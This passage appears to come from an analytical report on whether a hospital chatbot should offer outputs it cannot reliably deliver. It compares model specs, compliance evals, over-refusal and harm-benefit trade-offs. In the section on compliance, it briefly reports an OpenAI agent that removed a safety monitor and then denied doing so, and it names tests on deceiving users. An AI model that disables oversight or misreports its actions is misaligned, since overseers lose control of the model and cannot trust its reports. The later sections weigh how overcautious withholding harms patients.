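Anthropic calls the corresponding document for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Character might be the better guide in a deployment that nobody foresaw, since an honest person wouldn't offer to do something they had no means of doing, but rules are easier for an outsider to turn into a test. No published comparison seems to show which approach leads to fewer offers that a chatbot can't reliably fulfill.

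### Whether models comply

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation a model will meet. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Training could easily have missed the case of a text-only hospital chatbot.

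In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time and believes most of the improvement is real, although a little of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. They can show that a model breaks a rule, but they have too few examples per rule to show that it rarely does. If a model passed all five examples for a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 43%.

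OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, includes two more specific tests, "Broken Search Tool" and "Blocker Deception", in its material on deceiving users. Judging by their names, these tests examine how a model behaves when something stops it from finishing a task. That is close to what happens after a patient accepts an offer the model can't fulfill, but such a test needn't include an offer.

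Constantin reports a recent case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. One incident is weak evidence of how often models misstate what they have done, and even weaker evidence about their offers. A hospital would get much better evidence from a few hundred of its own chatbot's offers than from a developer's statement of intentions.

### Whether caution withholds too much

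Every remedy that removes offers also removes some good ones. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that if a model follows instructions only literally, it fails to use its abilities "where they are most needed". The experiments with writers and programmers support this, since suggestions saved time or improved the work. Patients who have no anatomy book and face a long wait for the clinic could lose the most if chatbots stopped offering help.

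How much patients lose when the offer is withheld depends on what the chatbot would have delivered. Suppose 100 patients accept a labelled diagram, and each good diagram does one unit of good while each bad one does four units of harm. With the generator that is right 18% of the time, the patients gain 18 units of benefit and suffer 328 of harm, so withholding the offer is easy to justify. With a generator that is right 75% of the time, they gain 75 and suffer 100, which is much closer. If a bad diagram did only two units of harm, the second generator would do more good than harm (75 against 50). The objection is therefore serious for the best current generators, and a hospital can't answer it without deciding how harmful a wrong label is.

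A small test can also lead the hospital to withhold good outputs. Suppose summaries succeed 92% of the time. With 50 trials and the 80% rule, they would pass only about 63% of the time, because a few unlucky results would pull the lower end of the interval below 80%. With 100 trials, they would pass about 94% of the time. Much of the loss that seems to come from caution is therefore due to the small number of trials, and the hospital can reduce it by paying for more grading.

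A chatbot can stop offering an output and still produce it on request. If the patient asks for a diagram, the chatbot can draw one, explain that the labels in its diagrams are often wrong and point him to a checked version. The over-refusal rate would show whether it still fulfils such requests.

What replaces a withheld offer also matters. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reports that GPT-5 became both safer and more helpful when it learned to give the most useful safe answer instead of refusing. That work is only an analogy, because it dealt with requests that could be dangerous, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and not with tasks the model does badly. But a hospital has a similar choice. If it deletes the chatbot's offer of a diagram without replacing it, its missed-help rate will probably rise. If the chatbot instead shows the patient a drawing that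 surgeons have checked, he gets the picture without the risk of a misplaced label, but the hospital has to pay for a library of checked drawings.
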